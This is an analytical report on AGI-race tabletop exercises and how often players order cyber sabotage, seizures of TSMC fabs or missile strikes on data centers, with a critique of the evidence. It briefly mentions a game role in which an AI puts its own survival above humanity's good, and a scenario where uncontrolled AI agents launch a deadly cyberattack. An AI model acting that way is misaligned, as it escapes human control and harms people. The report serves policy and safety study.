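# Physical attacks on data centers and chip plants in simulated AGI crises

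## What these exercises simulate and why compute becomes a target

In tabletop exercises about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a player acting for a government sometimes orders an attack on a rival's data center or chip plant to stop the rival from reaching AGI first. Facilitators mostly recall the side that was behind giving the order. Academics and think tanks have run such exercises since the late 2010s. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's National Security Adviser, says in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* that White House officials played out similar races from 2022. He would not disclose how they ended. Outsiders know about these games largely from the memories of the people who ran them, plus a few accounts by players.

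AGI here means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Intelligence Rising, the best documented of the games, calls the top of its technology tree "radically transformative AI". In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) define this as AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. They expect the first state to reach it to gain, or at least appear to gain, a decisive strategic advantage. A player in second place who believes this has a reason to act before the rival gets there.

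### Why compute

Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised AI chips in data centers, that developers use to train and run AI models. A national AI effort also depends on researchers, data and algorithms, but compute is harder to shelter, which helps explain why players target the buildings. Researchers can move, and a company can keep copies of its algorithms in several countries. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks this hardware, defines an AI data center as one or more neighbouring buildings (usually less than 10 km apart) that run AI chips under one owner or operator. A data center can therefore be a whole campus, and a strike that wrecks one building may leave most of it working.

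Epoch AI's database covers 96 AI data center campuses, more in the United States than anywhere else. The one with the most compute, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100s, the chip usually used as the unit of comparison. No Chinese site in the public data comes close. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. So in a game where China is the runner-up, most of the hardware that decides the race is on the other side's territory.

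Large AI data centers cannot be hidden. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains that its analysts estimate each site's capacity from satellite images, because the chillers that cool the chips are too big to conceal, and check the result against building permits. Builders of the sites they followed took between 1 and 3.6 years to get from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, at a typical cost of about $30 billion. Connor Martin argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk to AI* (2026) that data centers are hard to defend because they are big and immobile, and hard to replace because they are slow and expensive to build.

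"A few sites" needs some qualification, because ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Five companies owned 71 percent of the AI compute that Epoch AI could trace at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers together use under half of the world's supply, and some of them rent from several cloud providers at once. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so even Colossus 2 holds less than 6 percent of the world's stock. A single developer can be far more exposed than these worldwide figures suggest (xAI had most of its compute in two data centers in one city), but a player who expects one strike to end a whole country's AI program misunderstands how the industry is laid out.

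Chip plants, or fabs, are the tighter bottleneck. The most advanced ones are in Taiwan and belong to TSMC, a key supplier to Nvidia. TrendForce reports that TSMC's first Arizona fab has produced chips in volume since late 2024 and that a second should follow in 2027. Once TSMC finishes the projects it had announced at the time of that report, Arizona will have about 30 percent of its capacity for the most advanced generations. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to the $165 billion it had committed there, enough for perhaps four more fabs on top of six. Most leading-edge capacity would still be outside the United States.

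Destroying a data center immediately stops whatever was running there. Destroying a chip plant leaves every existing model running, but the world's stock of chips then grows more slowly and replacements for lost chips become scarce. The players of Intelligence Rising seem to have recognized early how much depends on compute. Its facilitators recall that compute became "highly contentious" in most games, and they added a separate mechanism for it after a participant asked for one.

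### What a tabletop exercise is

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated role-play in which people acting as governments or companies respond to an unfolding scenario. It takes more effort than a decision game, where a group talks through a prompt for an hour or two, but much less than a full-scale wargame, which can run for a week and take a year to prepare.

Intelligence Rising usually has four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, written in its own words, and decides how to spend its research effort. Teams choose without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator resolves all the choices at once. A team can keep its choices secret even afterwards. A full session takes four to five hours and uses cards and dice, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

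The referee, called a "facilitator" in many exercises, decides what players' actions achieve. This process, known as adjudication, can rely on dice, rules or judgement. Large wargames give the job to a separate group called a white cell. In a small game one person often does all of it, and no rule book covers every case because players may attempt anything they can describe. TIME's reporter watched a session in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That result came from the moderator or the rules he was applying, so the chip plants came under threat before anyone playing China had proposed a move against them.

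Other formats leave less room for an attack to play out. In the think tank RAND's "Day After" exercises, participants advise the US President in a meeting that a simulated National Security Advisor leads. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one such scenario. The scenario opens with intelligence that China has decided on a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months, and in the second turn an American company reports that it has reached AGI. Participants could recommend a strike, but there would be no rival team to respond to it. Girven, who works on the program, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours by October 2025, and RAND's page on its *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

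These exercises are not forecasts. Each game produces one sequence of events, shaped by its players, rules and referee, without assigning it a probability. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), by the designers of Intelligence Rising, describes role-play as a way "to predict a possible future if certain strategies are employed", so the prediction depends on the strategies players choose. The designers deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than they expected in reality, to unsettle the players, though they have since said that the real pace turned out closer to the game's than they had thought. They also assume that very powerful AI is near and probably dangerous. Even if players launched missiles in a tenth of all games, that would not mean the real chance is one in ten.

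The games are not experiments either, because nobody changed one condition while holding the rest fixed across the 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher and colleagues review. Three facilitators ran the sessions, with small differences in how they resolved actions. About half took place in the United Kingdom, mostly with groups already interested in AI. The facilitators filled in a record form after only 17 of the games. They also designed the game and co-wrote the paper, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Their account can show that informed people under time pressure do think of attacking, and what reasons they give for it.

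Strategists have nonetheless begun to use such exercises as evidence of how real governments might act. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to superintelligence, includes among its evidence the facilitators' judgement that the state that is behind "will likely feel justified in launching such attacks". The facilitators based that judgement on watching people play governments.

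### From espionage to open attack

A government that wants to interfere with a rival's AI program has many options short of a missile. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes that states will deter each other by threatening to disable each other's AI projects, arranges them by severity. With some steps split and a blockade added, the range runs as follows:

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building, by hacking or by bribing staff. Players of Intelligence Rising do this from the first turns.
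2. Theft of model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that make it work. The owner still has its copy afterwards, so the thief catches up without slowing anyone down.
3. Cyber sabotage. Hackers or insiders tamper with weights or training data, or quietly degrade a training run, so that the finished model disappoints and its makers may not know why.
4. Covert physical damage. An insider tampers with equipment at a fab, or malware breaks machinery, as Stuxnet did in Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The state responsible hopes to deny it.
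5. Blockade or seizure. A navy stops chips from leaving Taiwan, or troops take over the plants.
6. Open attack on a data center or fab with missiles, drones or bombs.

Wider war lies beyond the last step. Players don't have to take the steps in order, and one action can combine two of them. The facilitators give the example of China and Tencent hacking Alphabet to halt its most advanced project, or to be able to steal the result if the project succeeds.

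A "physical attack", or kinetic strike, is a state's open use of missiles, drones, bombs or troops against a facility. "Sabotage" is covert disruption, usually by hackers or insiders, that the attacker hopes to deny. The fifth step is only partly a physical attack by this definition. A blockade is an open use of force, but it does not count because it acts on shipping and leaves the fab untouched. Occupying a fab with soldiers does count, even if they break nothing.

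An open cyberattack doesn't fit neatly into either definition. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes states attacking a data center's cooling systems, or a nearby power plant, in a way the victim can plainly see. Chips could overheat and the site could lose power, much as after a bombing, and the attacker might not bother to deny it. Because the attacker uses code, this counts here as a cyberattack, which ranks below a physical one. The drawback of classifying attacks by their means is that a hack that ruins a hall full of chips ranks below a drone strike that does minor damage to a roof. But the choice matches how the games work. Intelligence Rising scores "cyber power" and "hard power" separately, and its facilitators had the impression that players felt they were breaking fewer norms when they used cyber power.

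Distinguishing physical attacks from cyberattacks also helps avoid over-counting. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in "quite a few games" the runner-up "launches an attack" on the front-runner, but the example beside that sentence is the hacking of Alphabet. Elsewhere they mention kinetic attacks in general terms and do not count strikes on data centers. They do recall roughly how often fabs were seized. In around a third of the most recent games, compute was the main factor in China's actions toward Taiwan, and the Chinese military invaded and took control of TSMC's plants.

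### What the attacker wants

An attacker may want to destroy a rival's capacity, delay the rival, or coerce it into doing something. Players and referees often don't say which, and an attack can achieve one of these aims while failing at another.

Destruction is the simplest to measure, by counting the chips and buildings lost, but it can mislead because permanent damage may interrupt most customers' work only temporarily. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Martin reports that by September, Amazon had concluded it could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of those facilities, but most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

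In a race, an attack usually matters for the delay it causes, and whether that delay is long enough depends on the size of the rival's lead. A six-month delay is enough for a runner-up who is three months behind to take the lead, but not for one who is a year behind. "Strike effectiveness" therefore means how much an attack lowers the chance that the rival reaches AGI first, or how long it delays the rival. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, which means it doubled every six months. A developer growing at that pace that lost half its chips would be back where it was six months earlier. It would then resume growing if new chips kept arriving on schedule, but the setback would last much longer if the fabs had also stopped. Intelligence Rising's facilitators similarly recall that disruptions to the chip supply tended to "slow, rather than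 stop" AI progress.

Coercion aims to change a rival's decisions, and the threat of another strike can matter more than the damage from the last one. In October 2026 Iran's security chief warned that data centers in the Gulf would be targets if fighting resumed. By then the Emirates were reviewing their plan for a ten-square-mile AI campus that Iran had threatened, according to press reports that Martin cites. For such a threat to work, the rival must have something left to lose and time to give way. A strike on the final turn of a game leaves the rival no time, so it is hard to call it coercion.

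The record of these games raises three questions. When did players move from sabotage to open attack? What happened afterward to the compute and between the two sides? Did the rules and referees make an attack look easier than it would be in reality?

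## Which exercises have recorded physical attacks, and how often

Public accounts describe one game in which missiles destroyed data centers, and between one and ten in which Chinese troops took over TSMC's chip plants. A player reported the missile strikes, and three facilitators recalled the invasions. The facilitators also recalled other military attacks but didn't say what the attackers hit. No participant appears to have attacked compute in the other exercises with public accounts, and in several of them nobody could have, because the format gave players no moves.

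These attacks reached different stages. Participants may discuss an attack and drop the idea, or a team may order one as its move for the turn. The referee may then resolve the attack by ruling on what it destroyed or captured. Accounts of these games do not always distinguish these stages.

### Intelligence Rising

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried an unstructured version of this game in July 2017 and gave it fixed rules two years later. Each turn represents two years. Each team has a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power. The facilitator uses the scores to decide how the team's actions turn out. Teams write their own policy actions, so any of them may order a missile strike or an invasion. Because the facilitator resolves secret actions in private, players who describe the game afterwards may not know about every operation.

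Gruetzemacher and colleagues list all 43 games they reviewed, from September 2020 to July 2024, with the type of client for each. Twenty-six were for university courses, think tanks and NGOs, training programs, and student groups. Four were for AI companies and two for insurers. No client is labeled as a government department, but three are listed only as "other". Most sessions had eight to 12 players in teams of two or three. The exceptions were five games with 20 to 60 players at conferences of the Effective Altruism community, many of whose members work on risks from AI. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance.

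For 17 of the games, the facilitators completed a form that asks for a narrative of the early, middle, late and final stages, and for a ranking of how strongly each of eleven themes featured. One theme is "military actions or threats" and another is espionage and cyber operations. The ranking therefore separates military activity from cyber operations, but it doesn't distinguish military threats from actual attacks. A researcher would have to read the narratives to learn whether anyone bombed a data center, and the article reproduces none of them. The facilitators also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games.

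The article's findings came from what the three facilitators later recalled. Each reread his own forms and listed the storylines he thought recurred, and then the three sorted the lists into clusters. Nobody went through every game to mark which ones had an attack. Each facilitator had run fewer than half of the games. Shahar Avin had run 20, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, including some they ran jointly.

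This history explains why the frequency is hard to determine. In the preprint's opening summary, races "often" produce rival blocs and the loser "uses military actions" to stop the winner. The phrase "quite a few games", with its example of a hack, comes from the same paper's table of results. Axios, reporting on the paper, wrote that governments falling behind "sometimes" resort to military action. All three accounts rest on the same recollections, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

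Elsewhere, the facilitators recall that teams used little hard power before the final stage of a game, except around Taiwan, and that players used nuclear weapons in "a few games". They also write that military conflict made a safe outcome less likely partly by "reducing datacenter capacity". That implies some data centers were damaged or lost, though the facilitators don't say in how many games or whether the attackers targeted them.

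The closest thing to a frequency is the facilitators' estimate that TSMC's fabs were seized in around a third of "the most recent games". They don't say which games count as "most recent". Their list has four games in 2024, 15 since the start of 2023 and 30 since the start of 2022, so a third could mean about one, five or ten games.

People have also played the game outside the 43 sessions. *Intelligence Rising*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, lists five versions for different audiences, including an educational board game. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on newer research into AI regulation, and the review leaves out every game that used it. If players with more policies to choose from are less inclined to fight, the review would not show it.

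### The AI Futures Project exercise

The AI Futures Project ran roughly 25 tabletop exercises while writing *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI that improves itself becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. It has since run more for outside players.

Steven Adler describes one of the later sessions in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people took part, including one who played the US President, another who played his chief of staff, and a third who represented the whole AI safety community. Each round took 30 minutes and represented a few months, with AI advancing at the pace of the forecast. Adler played the AI itself, and a dice roll determined that it would put its own survival ahead of what was good for humanity. No one plays the AI in Intelligence Rising. An AI with its own aims has a stake in who controls the data centers, so games that include one have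 another party that might want to seize or protect them.

In one game from this family, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centers and removed much of the world's compute, according to a player's written account. The game was a variant in which China's leaders were unusually competent and unusually worried about AI. The account is the clearest public record of a resolved physical attack on data centers in an AGI exercise. The same player reported no strikes in an earlier game, in which the United States led an agreement to pause AI development.

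The post is good evidence that the strikes took place in the game. The player wrote it the same day, and someone who had helped run the session replied in detail without disputing the strikes. The post is much weaker evidence about the circumstances. The game took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, and the player withheld their own role and the names of the others. The player also did not say who fired the missiles or how the referee settled the result.

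Other groups have borrowed the format. Sentient Futures, an organization concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, adapted it for animal advocates. The organizers ran the original once to learn how it worked, tested a version about farming, and then held the session described in *AGI × Animals Wargame*. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw and played governments, AI companies, meat producers, funders and campaigners in four rounds over three hours.

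The organizers list no attack on a data center or fab among the main events of the Warsaw game, though they were writing for animal advocates and might have left out a minor one. American companies developed AGI after the second round. The United States tightened its controls on chip exports, a pause agreement collapsed, and China began stockpiling food. By the last turn both blocs showed signs of mobilizing for a world war. Players could evidently use violence, because one of them, acting as a donor to animal causes, tried to assassinate the US President.

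### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND's exercises last two hours and usually have 10 to 16 participants, who act as the President's advisers in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They hear a briefing and discuss courses of action that their fictional staff have prepared. RAND's researchers write the second turn's briefing in advance, so it stays the same whatever the advisers recommend, even if they recommend bombing a Chinese data center.

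Unlike most other organizers, RAND has a dedicated notetaker at each session. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario in unusual detail. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts, but the mix varied a lot between runs. Nine of the 12 participants in the third run were junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth was a current or former official.

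The scenario begins with a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants did not know at first who was responsible. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war and would require a forceful response to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. They also discussed isolating data centers that might be compromised, which they considered worthwhile whoever was responsible. The military force they discussed was not meant for use against the data centers. In the second turn, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack.

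In the scenario closer to an AGI race, China launches a $200 billion program. Predd and colleagues found that participants who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity leaned towards "actions to counter China's AI progress" or speeding up American work. Those who put safety first were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. "Actions to counter" could include export controls, hacking or missile strikes, and the published summary doesn't specify which of these participants recommended.

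That vagueness comes partly from RAND's method. Its analysts search the notes for the judgements participants found hard, the capabilities they wished they had and the plans they thought someone should write. They don't tally how many participants favored a strike. If someone recommended one, the report might mention only that officials need better intelligence on Chinese data centers.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten more runs with 119 participants. The crisis is a pandemic that starts with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI, so these runs provide little evidence about attacks in an AGI race. The three reports cover 20 of the hundreds of runs that RAND has now held.

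### Workshops and single sessions

The published accounts of some exercises give the premise but almost nothing about what players did. In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran a simulation in Washington in which participants played American agencies, such as the CIA, and foreign governments, including China's. The crisis began with a possible loss of control at an AI company and grew to include signs that China might have reached AGI. This is very close to the situation in which a runner-up might attack. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) reports that teams debated what a proportionate response would be, but not what moves they made or how the simulation ended.

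The participants in a workshop in Ottawa the month before were closer to government decision-makers. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held it with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended under the Chatham House rule, including security and intelligence officials. They discussed written scenarios for AI in 2030 but made no moves, so nobody could order an attack.

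*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) is the organizers' account of the day. In one of its scenarios, several companies or states reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, at about the same time, partly because none of them feels sure enough of its lead, or safe enough from a counterattack, to destroy its competitors first. The scenario therefore assumes that no pre-emptive strike takes place. In their recommendations, participants raised the related idea that states might agree on "protocols for scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation" to make sudden escalation less likely.

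The 12 players in the Paris session that TIME covered were former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American export ban put Taiwan's fabs in danger, but no team had ordered an attack on them by then.

| Exercise | Runs | Could players attack compute? | What is on record | Strength of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 reviewed, others played | Yes, by any means | **Cyberattack:** common. **Seizure:** TSMC's fabs, in about a third of "the most recent games". **Destruction:** some loss of data center capacity, uncounted | Fair for general patterns, poor for numbers: three facilitators' memories and 17 unpublished forms |
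| AI Futures Project | About 25 before *AI 2027*, more since | Yes | **Destruction:** missiles destroyed data centers in one game (resolved) | Good for that one event, no use for frequency: a player's post |
| AGI × Animals Wargame | One written up, after two trials | Probably | Mobilization for war, no reported attack on compute | Fair: organizers' list of main events |
| Paris session | One | Probably | Higher odds of an invasion of Taiwan, no reported attack | Fair: a reporter's eyewitness account |
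| RAND, China's AGI program | Six | Could only recommend it | **Discussed:** unspecified "actions to counter" China's progress | Notetakers present, but the results are condensed into themes |
| RAND, rogue AI agents | Four | Could only recommend it | **Discussed:** force against China, isolating data centers | Same, with more detail published |
| RAND, AI-made virus | Ten | Could only recommend it | A pandemic, with little bearing on an AGI race | Same |
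| Institute for Security and Technology | One | Unclear | Premise and topics of debate only | None on this question |
| CIGI and Privy Council Office | One | No moves | **Discussed:** sabotage and retaliation | Fair: organizers' summary |
| White House exercises | Unknown | Unknown | Secret | None |

### Why nobody can calculate a rate

Calculating how often players physically attack compute requires the number of games in which someone did and the number in which someone could have, and nobody has published either. "Quite a few" out of 43 games might mean six or 20, and it includes hacking as well as physical attacks.

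The 17 forms would give only a rough estimate of how often attacks occurred. If five of them described a physical attack on compute, the rate across all 43 games could be anywhere from 12 percent, if none of the 26 undocumented games had one, to 72 percent, if all of them did. The true rate would presumably lie well inside that range, but facilitators may have been more likely to fill in a form after an eventful game, or to skip it after a long one, and outsiders can't tell.

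A rate pooled across the exercises would be even less reliable. Counting RAND's 20 published runs as games without an attack would lower the rate sharply, although nobody in those runs could have carried one out. The Warsaw game also counts as a game without an attack on compute, but it stopped with both sides close to war, and an attack might have come in a fifth round.

Published accounts are also a skewed sample. Players of the AI Futures exercise decide whether to write about it, and a game in which missiles destroyed much of the world's compute is more tempting to write up than one that ended in an uneventful negotiation. Accounts of two or three games out of several dozen therefore aren't enough to conclude that strikes happen in a third of games.

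The choice of players may also bias how often attacks occur, though the direction and size of the bias are unknown. People from AI safety circles are more likely than most to believe that the first AGI will be decisive, which could make them quicker to attack, but they have also spent more time than most thinking about catastrophe, which could make them slower. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that their players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, so the Chinese leaders who seized TSMC in these games were mostly played by Westerners. Many of the players were less at ease playing Chinese actors than Western ones.

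The sessions are not independent trials either, because the three facilitators regularly told each other what had happened in their games and adjusted how they ran the next ones. If one facilitator found that a seizure of TSMC made for a good crisis, the others would have heard about it, and several similar games might then reflect that facilitator's idea as much as the players' separate decisions.

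The detailed public record includes few serving officials, whose choices would matter most. Sullivan has not disclosed the results of the White House games, and other governments may have run exercises in secret. The best-documented sample is also getting old. The last of its 43 games took place in July 2024, before Iran's drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. Players who have seen that happen may find striking a data center less outlandish, or may have a better sense of how quickly customers recover.

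## What led players from sabotage to physical attack

Players of Intelligence Rising usually hack each other from the first turns but make little use of their armed forces until near the end, except around Taiwan. The side that is behind then attacks when it believes the leader is about to deploy radically transformative AI. This sequence combines remarks from different parts of the review by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, because the three facilitators don't describe any single game turn by turn. Not every game followed it, and some ended in negotiations instead.

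### How a game escalates

Early in a game, teams use cyber power to steal or sabotage research. Governments do this more than companies do. In one of the facilitators' examples, the US government and Microsoft jointly hack a secret Tencent project to build radically transformative AI. In another, China bribes Chinese citizens who work at Western AI companies to reveal secret research. In the preprint of their article, Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that victims were often surprised to realize late in the game that a whole session's progress might count for nothing because they had failed to secure it.

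Cyber power grows during the game as teams spend actions on it and gain tools from the technology tree, such as automated discovery of software flaws and autonomous cyber weapons. By the late game, one bloc often leads in cyber power while the other leads in AI research, so the first can steal the second's work. Defenders sometimes pool their cyber power against an attack they expect, but they can still lose to a bad dice roll. Occasionally a team gains such a large advantage in cyber power that the game ends before anyone reaches the top of the technology tree.

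Relations between the blocs have usually soured by the time a player thinks about using missiles. The game's global stability score starts at 7 out of 10. In the facilitators' example, it drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn because the United States and China have committed hostile acts against each other and nobody has dealt with the harm from new AI products. Each turn represents two years, so the imaginary world has been deteriorating for six to eight years by then.

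In the final stage, the runner-up attacks, a pattern the facilitators call "bad losers". They have seen it from China with Tencent and from the United States with Alphabet or Microsoft, which suggests that being behind matters more than which country a team is playing. But their example of a bad loser is the cyber operation against Alphabet, and there is much less evidence about open force. The facilitators remark that hard power is "one avenue" for the runner-up to slow the leader at the end of a game, and they discuss kinetic attacks in a footnote.

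A severe shock late in the game does not always lead to an attack. The facilitators recall that when one team stole another's most advanced research on the last turn, some games escalated into cyber or military attacks, while others moved to hurried talks between the blocs. In some games nobody reacted, and both blocs went ahead with deployment and rolled dice to find out whether their AI was safe.

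A threshold is a condition that made a physical attack acceptable, whether players stated it or a referee inferred it afterwards. Nearly all the evidence from Intelligence Rising is inferred. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't quote any player explaining an order to attack. The facilitators were present and heard some of the teams' discussions, but eight of the 43 games were entirely online, where they found it harder to follow the many private chats and video calls. They could easily have missed a team's real reasons.

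### The rival is about to deploy

The facilitators worry most about attacks made when a rival seems about to deploy. This fits the timing they recall, since runners-up tend to attack in the final stage, which is also when the leaders deploy. But the timing would be equally well explained if players take more risks when they know the game is about to end, as they may, because they won't have to live with the results. Deployment and the end of the game usually coincide in Intelligence Rising, so the facilitators' recollections aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

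Still, a runner-up has good reason to expect the leader to press ahead. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the option of waiting because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players knew about the dangers and had argued for caution earlier in the same game.

The runner-up also has to know how close the leader is. In the facilitators' example, China learns about Alphabet's project either from published research or through espionage. Hacking in the early turns can therefore provide the warning that prompts a later attack. Secrecy protects the leader until a rival discovers the project. If that happens on the last turn, the rival has no time for sanctions or patient diplomacy, and only drastic options remain.

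An imminent deployment can't alone explain an attack. More than one team often reaches radically transformative AI on the final turn, so a team close behind the leader can try to finish too. Attacking makes more sense for a team that expects to miss out and considers that intolerable.

### Fear of permanent domination

The facilitators attribute the attacks mainly to the runner-up's fear of losing its independence for good. They reason that without a treaty guaranteeing what happens to other states afterwards, any state not allied with the winner could see deployment as a threat to its existence. They base this partly on what they watched, recalling that careful, well-run safety efforts "frequently" came to nothing because a state that was behind started a conflict to stop its rival from locking in its power and values.

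The leader in AI could promise to leave everyone else alone, but the promise would be hard to believe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues imagine that China has agreed to let Western states develop their own advanced AI if China gets there first. Once China had done so, it would no longer need anyone's consent and could change its mind. The facilitators think a credible guarantee would require technical limits built into the AI systems and inspectors to verify them. Governments have never cooperated that closely on their most sensitive military technology.

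The terms would also be difficult to settle. A winner might bar other states from building their own AI but offer them access to its system. If China won and offered those terms, Western governments could come to depend on an AI that followed Chinese principles on censorship and surveillance. Some states also want things that a guarantee of everyone's autonomy would rule out. The facilitators mention Russia's annexations and China's claim to Taiwan.

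The facilitators describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, but running the games made them more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states, because they consider a catastrophe far worse. They now regard such agreements as critical whenever a single AI system is likely to dominate. They reached this judgement after seeing many games, but they don't compare games that had such a guarantee with games that didn't. Agreements of any kind were rare, so the comparison might show little.

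The AI Futures Project's game with the missile strikes built fear of domination into the China role. According to the player's account, the premise was that China's leaders found both a catastrophe caused by AI and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, and the player thought China had nothing to offer an American side that was ahead and didn't want to slow down. China therefore had a motive to attack, but the player doesn't say who fired the missiles, so the game doesn't show that fear of domination led to the strikes. One of the people who helped run the game thought China should have pushed harder for a deal early on.

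### A leader that ignores safety

The facilitators write in a footnote that a state may resort to a "kinetic" attack when the leading companies in another country take too few safety precautions. They say China does this more often, typically when two American companies are racing each other and neglect safety to stay ahead. It tends to happen in games where neither government has been much involved. In those games, American companies pull ahead of Chinese ones, and China sometimes responds with violence.

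The footnote gives two circumstances in which poor safety leads to an attack. In one, the attacking government disagrees with the other side about how much safety measures are worth. In the other, its concerns about national security outweigh its concerns about AI safety. In the second case, the leader's carelessness may make the situation more alarming, but the government attacks mainly because it is worried about its own security, not to make AI safer.

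When two American companies are racing each other, China is behind, and its player has reason to fear both an accident and permanent American dominance. The facilitators don't describe a game in which only one of these dangers was present. They do recall runners-up also attacking leaders with strong safety efforts, which suggests that a leader doesn't have to be reckless to be attacked. A player who is far enough behind could fear a rival with safe and obedient AI more than a reckless one.

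The safety motive may sometimes have been sincere. Players acting as China tended to prioritize safe AI, often by devoting their own or Tencent's research to it, and the facilitators judged them at least as diligent as players acting as the United States. A player who had spent several turns on safety while two American companies ignored it could sincerely believe that a strike would prevent a disaster. But the facilitators also report that in most games, teams used underhanded methods in private and condemned the same behavior in public, so a player who wanted to attack for other reasons could have cited safety to make the attack look respectable.

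### A broken agreement

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop AI jointly, and cheating was common in those that did. Under an optional procedure, the facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply or cheat, and how easy it is to cheat depends on how much effort the parties put into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial AI research decides to cheat.

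The deals that players drafted in a hurry at the end were the most fragile. The facilitators recall that cheating on these often led to cyber conflict, military conflict or both "in the closing minutes". Governments had prepared much more in the few games that combined nationalized companies with international cooperation, but even there deception sometimes caused the agreement to collapse, and fighting or hacking followed.

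The procedure probably encourages some of the cheating, because a private question about whether to cheat puts the idea in front of every team, including teams that might not have thought of it. A broken agreement might then lead to an attack for more than one reason. The victims may want to punish the cheat, or they may be reacting mostly to the discovery that a rival they thought had paused is close to deployment. The facilitators don't say which of these motives they saw, or how many of the conflicts involved physical force.

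### Sabotage that fails

Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't describe any case in which players tried hacking first and turned to missiles when it failed. They may have seen some, because a late cyber operation depends on dice and a team with weak cyber power may have a strong army. But the rules make this sequence awkward. The facilitator resolves all actions together, so a team that orders a hack on the final turn can't wait to see whether it works before launching a strike. It must either use both of its policy actions to order the two together or choose one.

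The facilitators' experience suggests that a successful cyber operation can also be dangerous. In the preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of critical secrets among the most likely triggers of a conventional or even nuclear war late in an AI race. Such a theft can erase a lead at once, leaving the team that was ahead with an equal and very little time to decide what to do. If that team turns to force, the usual explanation, that losing teams attack, doesn't apply. The facilitators don't say which side tends to attack after a theft.

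### What RAND's participants said

RAND's notetakers hear participants argue their case, so their notes come closer to recording stated reasons. In the six runs of Two Moonshots, RAND's scenario about China's $200 billion program, support for more aggressive options went together with the beliefs that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage over the other and that little time remained to respond.

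Predd and colleagues found that participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its normal procedures. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but damage "strategic and crisis stability" with China. Crisis stability means that neither side in a confrontation feels pressure to strike first. Some participants were evidently willing to risk it if they thought coming second would be bad enough.

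How much time participants thought they had depended on what they meant by AGI. Someone who thinks of AGI as a system that can immediately speed up weapons research will want to act within weeks, while someone who thinks of it as a high score on a set of tests may see years of ordinary competition ahead. Participants also questioned China's 12-month schedule and the American company's claim to have reached AGI. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Without that ability, a president couldn't tell whether the conditions for drastic action had been met.

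These findings agree with what the facilitators of Intelligence Rising inferred, and they come from a separate team using a different format. That makes it more credible that people become more aggressive when they think a rival is close to a permanent lead. The findings don't show that the same people would bomb a data center. "More aggressive" could mean many things, and many of the measures participants supported were domestic: more investment, looser energy regulation, and access for AI companies to sensitive or classified data. A president might have to bypass normal procedures for some of those too.

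The participants' side wasn't clearly behind. American intelligence had reported only that China had decided to start its program, and the company that later said it had reached AGI and wanted government support was American. The participants were therefore reacting to the idea of a Chinese lead, which hadn't happened in the scenario.

### Why hacking seemed more acceptable than force

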